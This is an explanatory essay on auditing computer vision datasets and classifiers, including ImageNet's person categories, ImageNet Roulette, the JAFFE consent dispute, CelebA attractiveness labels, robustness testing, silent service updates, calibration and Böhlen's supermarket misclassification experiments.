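Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, read the papers behind six benchmark datasets and followed five steps in each: choosing the task, choosing the categories, collecting pictures, labeling them and evaluating the result. The choice of categories depended heavily on the practical uses the creators had in mind and on which pictures they could download, and it favored things that a word can describe unambiguously. An auditor who examines only the labels would miss those earlier decisions.

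When Yang and colleagues audited the categories for people, they asked 12 graduate students to flag any that might be unsafe. The students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832. According to Ruiz, 438 of these were offensive in any context, and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend if someone applied them wrongly. The students had instructions to flag a category when they were unsure, according to Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*. This partly explains the high total.

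The team also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each category brought a picture to mind. Only 158 of the 1,239 unflagged categories scored 4 or more. About 94 percent of the full list was therefore either unsuitable or hard to show in a photograph. Yang and colleagues warn that even an inoffensive label may be impossible or inappropriate to infer from a person's appearance.

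### ImageNet Roulette

In *Excavating AI*, media scholar Kate Crawford and artist Trevor Paglen criticize the same list from outside, after two years of studying hundreds of image collections. They examine a dataset at three levels: how its categories nest inside each other, the categories themselves, and single pictures with their labels.

ImageNet had problems in its hierarchy of categories, in the categories themselves and in the labels on individual images. The hierarchy placed a term for intersex people under "bisexual", which was in turn under "sensualist". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. A photograph of a woman asleep in an airplane seat, with her arm around her pregnant stomach, was labeled "snob".

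Crawford and Paglen wanted to see what a classifier would learn from such material. Leif Ryge, a developer at Paglen's studio, trained a neural network only on the categories for people, leaving out proper nouns. Anyone could upload a picture to the resulting website, ImageNet Roulette. A face detector passed each face it found to the classifier, and the site returned the picture with a box around the face and a label. If the detector found no face, the classifier labeled the whole picture. The site did not store what people uploaded.

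ImageNet Roulette went viral in September 2019, as its creators, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of training images at the Fondazione Prada's gallery in Milan. Ruiz reports that the site labeled an editor at *The Verge* a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of color reported getting racist slurs. One Black user wrote that the site returned only words for Black people, whatever picture they uploaded, although its roughly 2,500 labels included "doctor" and "parent".

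The website worked very well as a demonstration. The category list had been public for ten years, but Crawford and Paglen say that technical conferences rarely discussed this part of it. The website applied the words to people who could recognize themselves and object. It also made clear that a network gets the same kind of training signal from "loser" as from "scuba diver", so it learns to assign both labels.

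It was much weaker as a measurement. Users chose which pictures to submit and which results to post, and they probably posted offensive results more often. The essay gives no rates for different groups. The reported difference between white users and users of color is plausible, but testing it would require a fixed set of portraits, like the one Kyriakou and colleagues submitted to the tagging services.

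The website's design may also have caused some of the strange answers. ImageNet's workers had approved whole photographs, in which clothing and setting often show what someone is doing, but the website usually gave the classifier just a face. Running the same selfies cropped and whole would have shown how much this mattered. The studio decided what to give the classifier and how to present its answers, so Paglen overstates the case when he writes, in *ImageNet Roulette*, that the project lets the training set "speak for itself".

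Ruiz calls the classifier "ImageNet technology", but ImageNet is a collection of pictures, and Paglen's studio built the classifier. ImageNet Roulette showed what a classifier could learn from ImageNet's categories for people, but not whether any company had trained one on them. Most research with ImageNet used the thousand benchmark categories, which include only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. A network trained on those had no "snob" or "loser" category. Crawford and Paglen write that such training sets are used in many working systems, which is likely, but they don't identify a product trained on ImageNet's categories for people.

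### Whether the artwork caused the removals

Ruiz's headline says that ImageNet would remove 600,000 images "after art project reveals its racist bias". Many readers took this to mean "because of". The dates make that unlikely:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2018 | Yang and colleagues begin their project on ImageNet |
| January 2019 | They disable downloads of everything except the thousand benchmark categories |
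| August 2019 | They submit their findings for peer review |
| September 12, 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| September 17, 2019 | They announce the removal of 600,040 pictures |
| September 27, 2019 | Crawford and Paglen close the website |
| March 11, 2021 | ImageNet reports that it has removed 2,702 categories of people |

Grba (2024), in *Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art*, calls the claim that the artwork prompted the removal "purely conjectural" and points out that the ImageNet team had started in 2018. He is right about the decision itself, since the team had finished its analysis before the exhibition opened. But he mistakenly writes that ImageNet removed 600,000 "synsets", its term for categories. ImageNet has only 21,841 synsets in total, and the team removed 600,040 pictures from the 1,593 categories it had flagged.

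The artwork may still have affected the timing. The team announced its plans five days after the opening, while its paper was still under review. Its post doesn't mention the artwork and states that the listed researchers alone "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the project. But the two groups were in touch. Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers, among the people who had given them feedback, help or conversation over the years. Either side could have influenced the other in private, and the public documents don't show whether that happened.

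Crawford and Paglen did not claim to have forced the removal. In the statement Ruiz quotes, they said the website had "achieved its aims" and welcomed the ImageNet team's first step. They also said the team was acting "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was", which is unfair to researchers who had been working on the problem for a year. Their own essay reports that the pictures of people became inaccessible in January. Technology Networks' *Can we make computer vision less biased* makes only the claim, which is hard to dispute, that the artwork brought more attention to the concerns.

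In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited several large image datasets, including 80 Million Tiny Images, an MIT collection whose categories came from WordNet. They found slurs among the labels. MIT withdrew the dataset and cited their paper in its notice.

By March 2021, ImageNet (2021) had removed far more than it first announced, leaving only about 130 categories of people in the full download. It could not change copies that people had already downloaded. Crawford and Paglen argue that withdrawing datasets also destroys evidence. When Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, researchers lost a way to trace faults in systems trained on it. Yang and colleagues published the identification numbers of the flagged categories, which partly solves this problem because auditors can still look up the labels without anyone redistributing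 the photographs.

The two groups also disagree about whether a dataset of people can be repaired. Yang and colleagues planned a tool that would balance the pictures in a category by gender, age or skin color. Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones would not fix the dataset, because deciding what a picture of a person means is always political. Balancing seems worthwhile for a category such as "programmer", where the pictures can mislead a classifier about who does the job. It would be pointless for "snob", and Yang and colleagues' ratings suggest that most categories on the list were more like "snob" than "programmer".

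### The dispute over JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen explained their method using a much smaller collection called JAFFE, which contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing six facial expressions and a neutral face. They wrote that its purpose was to help machine-learning systems recognize emotions. They found several assumptions in it, including that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to her true emotional state.

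Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with two psychologists, disputes nearly all of this in *“Excavating AI” Re-excavated* (2021). Lyons explains that the three took the pictures in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how the visual cortex represents faces. Sixty Japanese women rated how strongly each picture showed each of the six expressions, and the researchers compared those ratings with the model. They trained no classifier, and Lyons is clearly right about the original purpose. A file that comes with the pictures warns that expressions are always mixtures, and that the label gives the expression the woman pictured was asked to pose.

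But the criticism fits other people's uses of JAFFE better than Lyons allows. A computer-vision researcher soon worked with him to train a network on it, and it became a common benchmark for classifying expressions. Anyone who trains a classifier on the pose labels is treating them as correct answers, whatever the accompanying file says. That is risky because, in JAFFE's own ratings, observers rated fear highest in only 25 percent of the pictures meant to show fear, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance. In a later study, 82 percent of Japanese participants but only 34 percent of Americans saw anger in one of the anger poses.

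Lyons knew about the problem. He vetoed his collaborator's claim that the network had outperformed people, and by 2007 he was publicly questioning the value of such benchmarks. The disagreement is partly about whether a dataset can contain an assumption its creators never held. It can, in the sense that a network trained on it will classify images as if that assumption were true, but an auditor then has to say who trained the network and for what purpose. Lyons advises critics to read a dataset's documentation and contact its creators before publishing, which would have been an easy way to avoid the mistake about JAFFE's purpose.

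His other complaint is about consent. In *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, Lyons (2020) says that the women had agreed to the use of their pictures in non-commercial scientific research. *Training Humans* displayed more than a hundred of these pictures for over five months, and Crawford and Paglen showed JAFFE again in January 2020 at a Prada event during Paris fashion week. Visitors and journalists photographed the displays, and the faces spread online. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which one of the women was recognizable, and she was dismayed when Lyons told her. He persuaded Getty to withdraw it but couldn't reverse the wider spread of the pictures.

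Most of what is known about how the artists and the Fondazione Prada responded comes from Lyons. He reports that they described the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research, which is hard to accept because the show sold tickets and a catalog. In an interview he quotes, Crawford said that people who saw their own face, or one they knew, could have it removed. This offer did little for women who did not know about the exhibition. Lyons (2021), in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, describes two tweets in which Paglen called him a harasser and a phrenologist and accused him of trying to shut down Paglen's publications. Lyons denies harassing anyone and says he let the Milan exhibition run its course.

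The response of the journal *AI & Society* gives some independent support to Lyons. The journal published the essay in 2021 and investigated after he complained. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the editor removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns". The journal also removed the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose, though the correction does not say the sentence was false. That sentence is still in the web version.

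Grba accuses Crawford and Paglen of the same inconsistency, since they object in the essay to collecting pictures of "unsuspecting people". The charge is fair, but it doesn't weaken their evidence about ImageNet's categories, and it need not discourage similar work. People submitted their own selfies to ImageNet Roulette, which did not keep them. In the essay, Crawford and Paglen covered the faces in their examples from ImageNet, and the label "snob" is just as absurd with the face hidden.

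### What "attractive" records in CelebA

Some labels are matters of taste, so counting errors in them makes little sense. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) examined a well-known dataset that includes such labels. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "gray hair", "wearing lipstick", "male" and "attractive". Its documentation contains little information about who assigned them, so an auditor can't trace the labels to people and instructions, as they can with ImageNet. The "male" label records a judgment from appearance, so "women" and "men" here mean people the labelers sorted that way.

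The audit had three stages. Park and He began by grouping the other 39 labels according to how often they occur together. If r is the correlation between two labels, the distance between them is:

d = (1 − r) ÷ 2

Labels that always appear together are at distance 0, and labels that never do are far apart. A clustering program merged the closest ones into seven bundles. Each picture then went to the bundle for which it had the largest share of the labels. The two biggest bundles gave these results, in percent labeled "attractive":

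| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, makeup, jewelry, smiling | 74.7 | 28.4 |
| Gray hair, baldness, facial hair, glasses, double chin, neckties | 5.9 | 9.9 |

Women were labeled attractive more often than men in six of the seven bundles, but the difference between the youthful and older bundles is much larger for women. The odds of getting the label (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) are 98 percent lower in the older bundle than in the youthful one for women, and 72 percent lower for men. An audit that compared only the overall rates would have found that the dataset favors women and missed this difference.

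The finding rests on remarkably few women. Park and He acknowledge that the older bundle contains few, and their regression figures are precise enough to work out how many. The odds for women in that bundle are:

e^(1.0812 − 3.8538) ≈ 0.0625 = 7 ÷ 112

The published standard error, 0.390, also fits those counts and no others with the same ratio, so the bundle contains 119 women, seven of whom have the label. The fall from 75 to 6 percent is still far too large to be chance. The reversal, in which older women do worse than older men, is not secure, because five more women with the label would have erased it.

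The bundle is also a poor measure of age. It mixes aging with body size, facial hair and formal dress, and includes the label "male". "Young" is only one of the 16 labels in the other bundle, so a gray-haired woman who smiles and wears lipstick could easily count as youthful. A more direct test would compare women labeled "young" with women who aren't, holding makeup and weight constant. Park and He rightly describe their results as consistent with a double standard, not as proof that the same face would get a different verdict.

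In the second stage, they trained a program that combines many small decision trees to predict the label "attractive" from the other labels. It was right for 79 percent of 40,520 test pictures. They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the labels that contributed to it. In separate programs for women and men, "chubby" and "receding hairline" tended to lower the prediction for women but not for men. Smiling raised it for women and lowered it for men. These results are better evidence about single traits than the bundles are, and they support a double standard about weight more strongly than one about age. They still can't isolate causes because the labels overlap; lipstick and heavy makeup, for example, nearly always appear together.

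In the last stage they trained a neural network on the photographs themselves and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a score. They averaged the highlights over the 64 highest-scoring pictures in each group. For young women the highlights fell around the nose and mouth, and for older men on the upper forehead. This is the weakest part of the audit, because a highlighted forehead could mean that the network responded to the hairline, wrinkles or lighting, and because the 64 top-scoring pictures are not typical of their group.

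The network's accuracy is of little use to an auditor here. The network was most accurate for older men, at 92 percent, probably because few of them have the label and a network that almost never assigns it will usually be right. Even a perfect score would only mean that the network had learned to reproduce the taste of some unknown labelers.

### Collections with no category list

Many general models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with captions from the web. These collections have no category list or instructions to examine, and they are much too large to look through, so auditors use software to label the people in them.

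Using trained models to measure bias in a dataset is circular, because the models are likely to have biases of their own, which limits how well they can measure the dataset's. Yang and colleagues point this out about an earlier study that used such models to estimate the age and gender of people in ImageNet. An auditor can reduce the problem by having people check a few hundred of the software's labels for each group and reporting how often they disagree with the software.

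The 2025 audit *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* applied this approach to a collection of about 400 million pictures and captions. Its software drew more than 276 million boxes around people and labeled each person's apparent gender and race. People labeled as male, Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with content about crime. The audit also compared the collection with the general model CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. How often words and genders occurred together in the data accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in the two models.

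This goes further than ImageNet Roulette because it connects a dataset to models that people use, but the connection is statistical. Other web collections probably contain similar associations, and a model trained on any of them might have turned out much the same. To find out whether these pictures caused the bias, someone would have to change them and retrain the model, which at this scale costs more than most outside auditors can afford.

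## Testing reliability in new settings and repeated runs

An auditor who cannot retrain a model can still test whether its answers remain reliable when conditions change. Developers usually report accuracy on held-out pictures, which they set aside from their own collection before training. This test exposes a network that has merely memorized its training pictures, but not one that relies on quirks of the whole collection, because the held-out pictures share those quirks.

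### New places, cameras and patients

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, show the problem clearly. One camera takes thousands of pictures of the same clearing, so a network can learn to connect a certain fallen tree with impala. If the test pictures come from the same camera, the fallen tree will help the network identify impala in those too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) found that classifiers trained on pictures from a handful of locations did poorly at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which introduces a model for British mammals, warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

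Accuracy can fall even when testers try to keep the setting the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a new ImageNet test set by closely following the original procedure. Classifiers did significantly worse on it, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark may therefore be a fair guide to which of two classifiers is better on similar pictures, even if it overstates how often either will be right.

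In medicine, the drop in performance varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, all of which found worse performance on outside data. One classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.1 percent at other hospitals. Another still caught about 85 percent of cases in a group of older trauma patients, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 people without the condition. An auditor could not have predicted this increase from the original score.

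### One source at a time

To test for this, an auditor collects pictures from several sources, such as clinics or cities, and does all the tuning on pictures from one source. Tuning can mean training a classifier, as Böhlen did for a test across supermarkets, or choosing the confidence score below which to ignore a vendor's labels. The auditor then runs the classifier on the pictures from the other sources without changing anything, and reports the results for each source separately.

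*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports how models performed on about 28,000 camera-trap pictures from Namibia, Kenya and Malawi. The main model, DeepFaune-SSA, had not been trained on any of these datasets. Its classifier had scored 0.991 out of 1 on cropped images of animals held out from its own collection. At the new sites, the full system identified the right species in 90 percent of pictures. The two figures are not fully comparable because the full system also has to find the animal, though it failed to do so in only 1.6 percent of pictures.

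DeepFaune-SSA correctly classified 91 percent of the pictures from the Namibian desert, 89 percent from the Kenyan savanna and 90 percent from the Malawian woodland. YOLOv10x, which has a different design but was trained on the same regional collection, correctly classified 64, 54 and 49 percent. A classifier's accuracy in a new place evidently depends on more than its training pictures.

Another model, SpeciesNet, scored 53 percent overall and 34 percent in Malawi, but it named the wrong species in only about 4 percent of pictures. In 32 percent it gave a correct but broader answer, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, which the test counted as an error. That rule makes sense for rangers who want an alert about one species, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how often SpeciesNet is wrong. The rule mainly lowered the score of SpeciesNet, the only one of the four models that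 the group running the test had not built.

Auditors can use their own pictures to avoid depending on developers' choices. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes an evaluation that did this with several camera-trap platforms. The evaluation found generally low to moderate success at identifying species and concluded that most users would still have to review the labels.

A combined score can hide weaker results at individual sites. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports an AUC of 0.870 for a lung cancer classifier on 1,484 outside slides. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive slide higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.) At two of the sites the AUC was only 0.772 and 0.808, although each had fewer than 100 slides. More than half of the 1,484 are scans from a single source, which ran largely the same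 slides through three scanners, so the same slide can count up to three times in the combined AUC.

### Small changes to the picture

Images from a new source differ from the earlier ones in many ways at once. To find out which differences matter, an auditor can change one thing at a time, for example by cropping a few pixels from the edge, dimming the light or blurring the background.

How bad a change to a picture looks to a person poorly predicts how much it lowers a model's accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in multiple-choice questions and tested 11 open models. On one set of questions, severe darkening lowered the nine main models' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Some kinds of resizing and distortion lowered accuracy by as much as 34 points. An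 auditor whose script resizes pictures before submitting them may therefore blame the classifier for errors the resizing caused.

Saxena and colleagues also asked the nine models the same set of questions without any picture, and the models still got 38 to 45 percent right from the wording and from guessing. An auditor who gives a general model a short list of labels to choose from should run this check too, because some of the model's correct answers may not depend on the photograph.

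Wei, Zhang and colleagues explain in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) that accuracy before and after a change is not enough to show what happened, because corrections can offset new errors. A fall from 90 to 88 percent could mean that 2 percent of the pictures went wrong and none improved, or that 12 percent went wrong and 10 percent improved. In the second case, the classifier is far less stable. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only by keeping both answers for each picture, as in the comparison of darker and lighter hands. Keeping the scores also helps, because a label may stay correct while its score drops below the level that a customer accepts. A passport office might then start rejecting a valid photograph without any change in accuracy.

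Editing image files takes much less work than taking new photographs, and Wei and colleagues tested whether edits can guide the choice of pictures to photograph. They used ImageNet pictures that other researchers had photographed again from screens and from prints. For each picture that a classifier got right, they averaged the correct label's score over a set of digital distortions, then ranked the pictures from lowest to highest. Across 44 classifiers, the lowest fifth contained 67 percent of the failures on mildly altered screen photographs and 45 percent of those on prints. When the pictures were ranked by their original confidence scores instead, the lowest fifth contained 58 and 36 percent. The distortions therefore help, but an auditor who can make only a few queries can get most of the benefit from the original scores.

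### The same question, asked again

A conventional classifier does the same arithmetic each time, so it should give the same picture the same label. General models usually generate text partly at random, so their answers to the same picture can vary.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models for this at Google. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is:

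R = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six correct answers give R = 1, and five give 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of its four values of R, so a single mistake in 24 answers cuts it from 1 to one third.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on one try. Their family scores, a very strict standard, averaged 86 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92 percent. The people who checked the original questions were right 91 percent of the time on one try, but nobody tested whether they could be right sixteen times in a row.

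Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, rather than from answers that varied. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied. It was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and 97.5 percent of the time on four tries in a row, so repeating the same questions would have revealed almost nothing new about it. An auditor of a strong model should probably spend more queries on close variants than on exact repeats.

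Errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. This is partly expected, since 58 percent of the questions included a picture. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added only 3 points to its family score on vision, compared with 42 on math and other rule-based tasks.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary photographs. The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and it generated most of the pictures with AI. The vision questions are about counting, colors, text, pointers and charts, so they are also weak evidence about how the models label people.

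### Silent updates

A company can replace the model behind a service without telling its customers. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, sent the same pictures to labeling services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft about every eight days, in two stretches over 11 months. In one unnamed service, the top label changed for 16 percent of 1,650 personal photographs and 6 percent of 5,000 pictures from a public benchmark. The vendors did not announce the changes. An auditor who monitored only the benchmark would have found a much lower rate of change, which is a good reason to include private pictures.

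Later changes were sometimes much larger. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) repeatedly tested commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60 percent of the 63 service-dataset pairs. On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, the accuracy of Everypixel's tagging service fell by more than 20 percentage points, and Google's service overtook it. Microsoft's accuracy rose by 10 points, but the gap between its results for women and men widened. A published estimate of the gap between groups can therefore become too low even when the product improves overall.

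Repeated tests need a record of every label and confidence score, not just the top label. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes services that added or dropped labels for the same picture, or replaced a label with a broader or narrower one. Confidence scores sometimes changed enough to cross a customer's threshold. Cummaudo and colleagues also found two services that changed the capitalization of their labels, which a case-sensitive comparison would count as thousands of new answers.

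To distinguish an update from ordinary variation, an auditor can send the whole set twice on the same day. If 1 percent of top labels differ between those two runs and 9 percent differ six months later, the service has almost certainly changed.

Frequent checks can be inexpensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 language-model services for more than four months. The results suggested that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method requests a single word or word fragment and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to it, which costs about 14 cents a year. An auditor could probably do something similar with an image classifier that returns scores, by resubmitting a few borderline pictures. Such checks matter because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers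 are using. Cummaudo and colleagues asked vendors to let customers keep using a version identified by its date, which would also let auditors repeat a test exactly.

### Whether 90 percent means 90 percent

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. To check this, an auditor sorts the answers into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. Suppose 1,000 pictures give these results:

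| Score | Pictures | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

This classifier is overconfident in every band. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the band's share of the pictures:

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085

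A model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 2,000 questions about pictures. Its average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6 percent of its answers were right. This gap may be partly due to how the researchers calculated confidence from very short answers. Even so, a customer who planned to have people check the low-scoring answers would have found none.

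Even a well-calibrated classifier's scores may not help identify its mistakes. If a classifier gave every label a score of 0.75 and was right three quarters of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers would have the same score. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, uses a single adjustment to make all the scores more or less extreme. This can correct overconfidence, but *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) explains that it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores didn't.

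The same paper cites Ovadia and colleagues, who found that confidence estimates get worse when the data change. An auditor should therefore make a separate table for each source. Submitting a picture with nothing in it is also worthwhile. When Cummaudo and colleagues uploaded a single white pixel, one service returned labels including "microwave oven", "sky" and "black", with scores from 51 to 95 percent.

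### Judging a single prediction

Calibration describes a classifier's predictions as a group, so it doesn't show whether the rejection of one person's photograph was reliable. In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria (2019) proposed measuring how much a single prediction would change if the developers had happened to collect somewhat different training data. If leaving out a few pictures of herons and counting others twice changes the answer from "heron" to "stork", the original answer is unreliable.

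The direct way to find out is called the bootstrap. A program draws a new training set of the same size at random from the old one, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. It trains a new network on that set, repeats the process many times and measures how much the predictions vary. Because so much retraining is expensive, Schulam and Saria estimate where the weights would have ended up:

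θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀)

Here θ stands for the trained weights and θ* for the estimated new ones. The list w counts how often each example appears in the new set, and w₀ is the original list, with every example counted once. L records how the error on each training example would change if the weights changed slightly. H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights. Where it curves steeply, even a small change in the weights would raise the error a lot, so they move little. The program makes the prediction with many versions of θ* and reports the spread of the results.

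This method needs more than black-box access, because calculating L and H requires both the weights and the labeled training examples. H is also difficult to store for large networks, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggested ways to avoid storing every entry but did not test them. They tried the method on eight small datasets, using a network with 50 hidden units that predicted numbers rather than labeling pictures. The method usually detected large errors better than the alternatives, but on data from a power plant no method did much better than guessing.

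A stable prediction can still be wrong, because every resampled set comes from the same collection. If the labelers called everyone in a lab coat a doctor, all the retrained networks would learn to do the same. The method is better at finding predictions that depend on little or contradictory evidence.

An auditor who trains a small classifier can run the bootstrap directly instead of approximating it. With around fifty pictures per label, retraining twenty times should be feasible, and the pictures whose predicted labels keep changing are good ones to examine by hand.

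## Learning from misclassification: the supermarket and Bali experiments

Looking through a classifier's mistakes by hand can suggest why it fails and sometimes draws attention to something outside the classifier. In *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, Böhlen describes a small network that mislabeled groceries. Its errors led him to notice a difference between stores for richer and poorer customers, and he calls this kind of result discovery in failure. But an explanation made after seeing the errors is only a guess until someone tests it on new pictures. Böhlen and his collaborators have offered many such explanations for errors on canned food, tropical plants and satellite images, but have tested only a few.

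### Three grocery stores

Böhlen collected several thousand pictures of groceries in three stores in western New York. The pictures covered five categories: beverages, canned goods, cereals, snacks and cleaning items. He trained a small network on the pictures from one store and tested it on those from the other two. Accuracy was about 90 percent, which he considered quite good for such a simple network, but it was much lower for canned goods and beverages than for the other categories.

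Böhlen looked through the pictures instead of switching to a stronger network, as most engineers would have done. He saw that cans and drinks differed between the stores in size, shape and arrangement. A store with less affluent customers was much more likely to shelve large cans in uniform rows, while one with wealthier, health-conscious customers sold small packages. He concluded that the features the network used to identify canned goods did not cover cheap bulk products, so its errors reflected an economic difference between the stores' customers.

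The network had only five labels, none of them about income. Böhlen accepts this and describes the discovery as "co-produced" by the classifier's behavior and an observer willing to look further. He used the errors to decide which pictures to examine. A stronger network might have labeled every can correctly and given him no reason to look. This is a good argument for studying errors before fixing them, even if his explanation turns out to be wrong.

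### The ten printed predictions

The paper prints the network's answers for ten pictures, all of canned goods. Sorted by confidence score, they are:

| Score | Predicted label | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | Beverages | No |
| 0.989 | Beverages | No |
| 0.983 | Canned goods | Yes |
| 0.977 | Canned goods | Yes |
| 0.965 | Canned goods | Yes |
| 0.874 | Beverages | No |
| 0.849 | Canned goods | Yes |
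| 0.617 | Snacks | No |
| 0.548 | Beverages | No |
| 0.429 | Snacks | No |

Only four of the ten labels are correct, although the average score is about 0.82. The two highest scores are both for wrong labels, so a customer who accepted only labels scored above 0.985 would have kept only those two.

These ten pictures don't measure accuracy or calibration, because Böhlen chose them to illustrate failure, and the network's results on them are probably worse than usual. If canned goods made up a fifth of the test pictures and the network got 60 percent of them wrong, those errors alone would reduce overall accuracy to 88 percent. Even if the ten had been a random sample, four correct would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 12 to 74 percent. All ten file paths begin with "tops", which is also the name of a supermarket chain in the region, so the pictures probably come from one store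 or chain and cannot show a difference between stores.

The errors suggest a simpler explanation than inequality. In four of the six, the network labelled canned goods as "beverages", and drinks also come in cans. A small network might confuse the two categories in any store. Accuracy on held-out pictures from the training store would help check this, but the paper doesn't report it. If canned goods did just as badly there, the differences between the stores would explain very little.

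### Can size or something else about the store

If Böhlen is right about size, the network should misclassify large cans more often than small ones. The paper gives no measured can sizes and no error rates by size, so readers cannot check. Even a clear gap would not be enough, because stores also differ in lighting, brands, shelf layout and how far back a photographer can stand. These invented numbers show how one of those differences could produce the same pattern:

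| | Large cans misclassified | Small cans misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Store B | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Store C | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both stores | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Size makes no difference within either store. Large cans look worse overall because most of them are in store B, where the network fails on 60 percent of all cans, perhaps because the lighting is dim. Statisticians call this confounding. To control for it, someone could record the store, the size printed on the can, the shelf arrangement, the brightness and whether the network was right for each of Böhlen's pictures, then compare large and small cans within each store. This would take more than 200 pictures. With the invented numbers, the combined within-store estimate has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, so a fairly large effect of size could go unnoticed.

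An experiment would be better. The auditor could buy a large and a small can of the same brand of tomatoes, put each in the same spot on the same shelf and photograph both from the same distance, then repeat this with other products in every store. The distance matters because the network receives only pixels, and a large can seen from two meters may fill as much of the frame as a small one seen from one meter. If the same errors appear when the camera is moved closer to a small can, the problem is how big the can looks in the picture, which depends on the photographer as well as the store.

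The economic claim can be tested without a classifier. Three stores are too few to link can size to income, since a store might sell large cans because many of its customers have big families or run restaurants. The opposite link is also plausible, because people who are short of cash may buy small packages, which cost less at the checkout. Measuring the cans in thirty stores, chosen from neighborhoods with a wide range of incomes, would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

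### What slippage covers

Böhlen says that standard measures such as precision and recall show how often a classifier confuses its categories, but are not designed to uncover "slippages in interpretation". He uses "slippages" loosely to cover at least two problems that an auditor should keep apart.

In the supermarket, "canned goods" was on the category list and was the right label for all ten printed pictures. If Böhlen is right, the network erred because it had learned the category from a narrow set of examples. "One store's canned goods are not another store's canned goods," he writes. More varied training pictures could fix this. In other cases, no label on the list fits the picture, and more training pictures will not help until someone changes the list.

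Böhlen also writes about "false similarities", which arise when two things share so many features that a system rates them as more alike than they are. His example involves text. In an earlier project, he showed that IBM's Watson attributed very similar character traits to the authors of the *Communist Manifesto* and the authors of an IBM annual report. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a system scores five traits from 0 to 1, and two authors differ by 0.05 on four of them and by 0.60 on the fifth. The average difference is:

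(4 × 0.05 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.16

Objects that share four of five traits look quite similar on average, even if the fifth trait is the only one that matters to the person asking. Cans of soup and soda could cause this problem, since both are metal cylinders with bright labels and often stand in neat rows.

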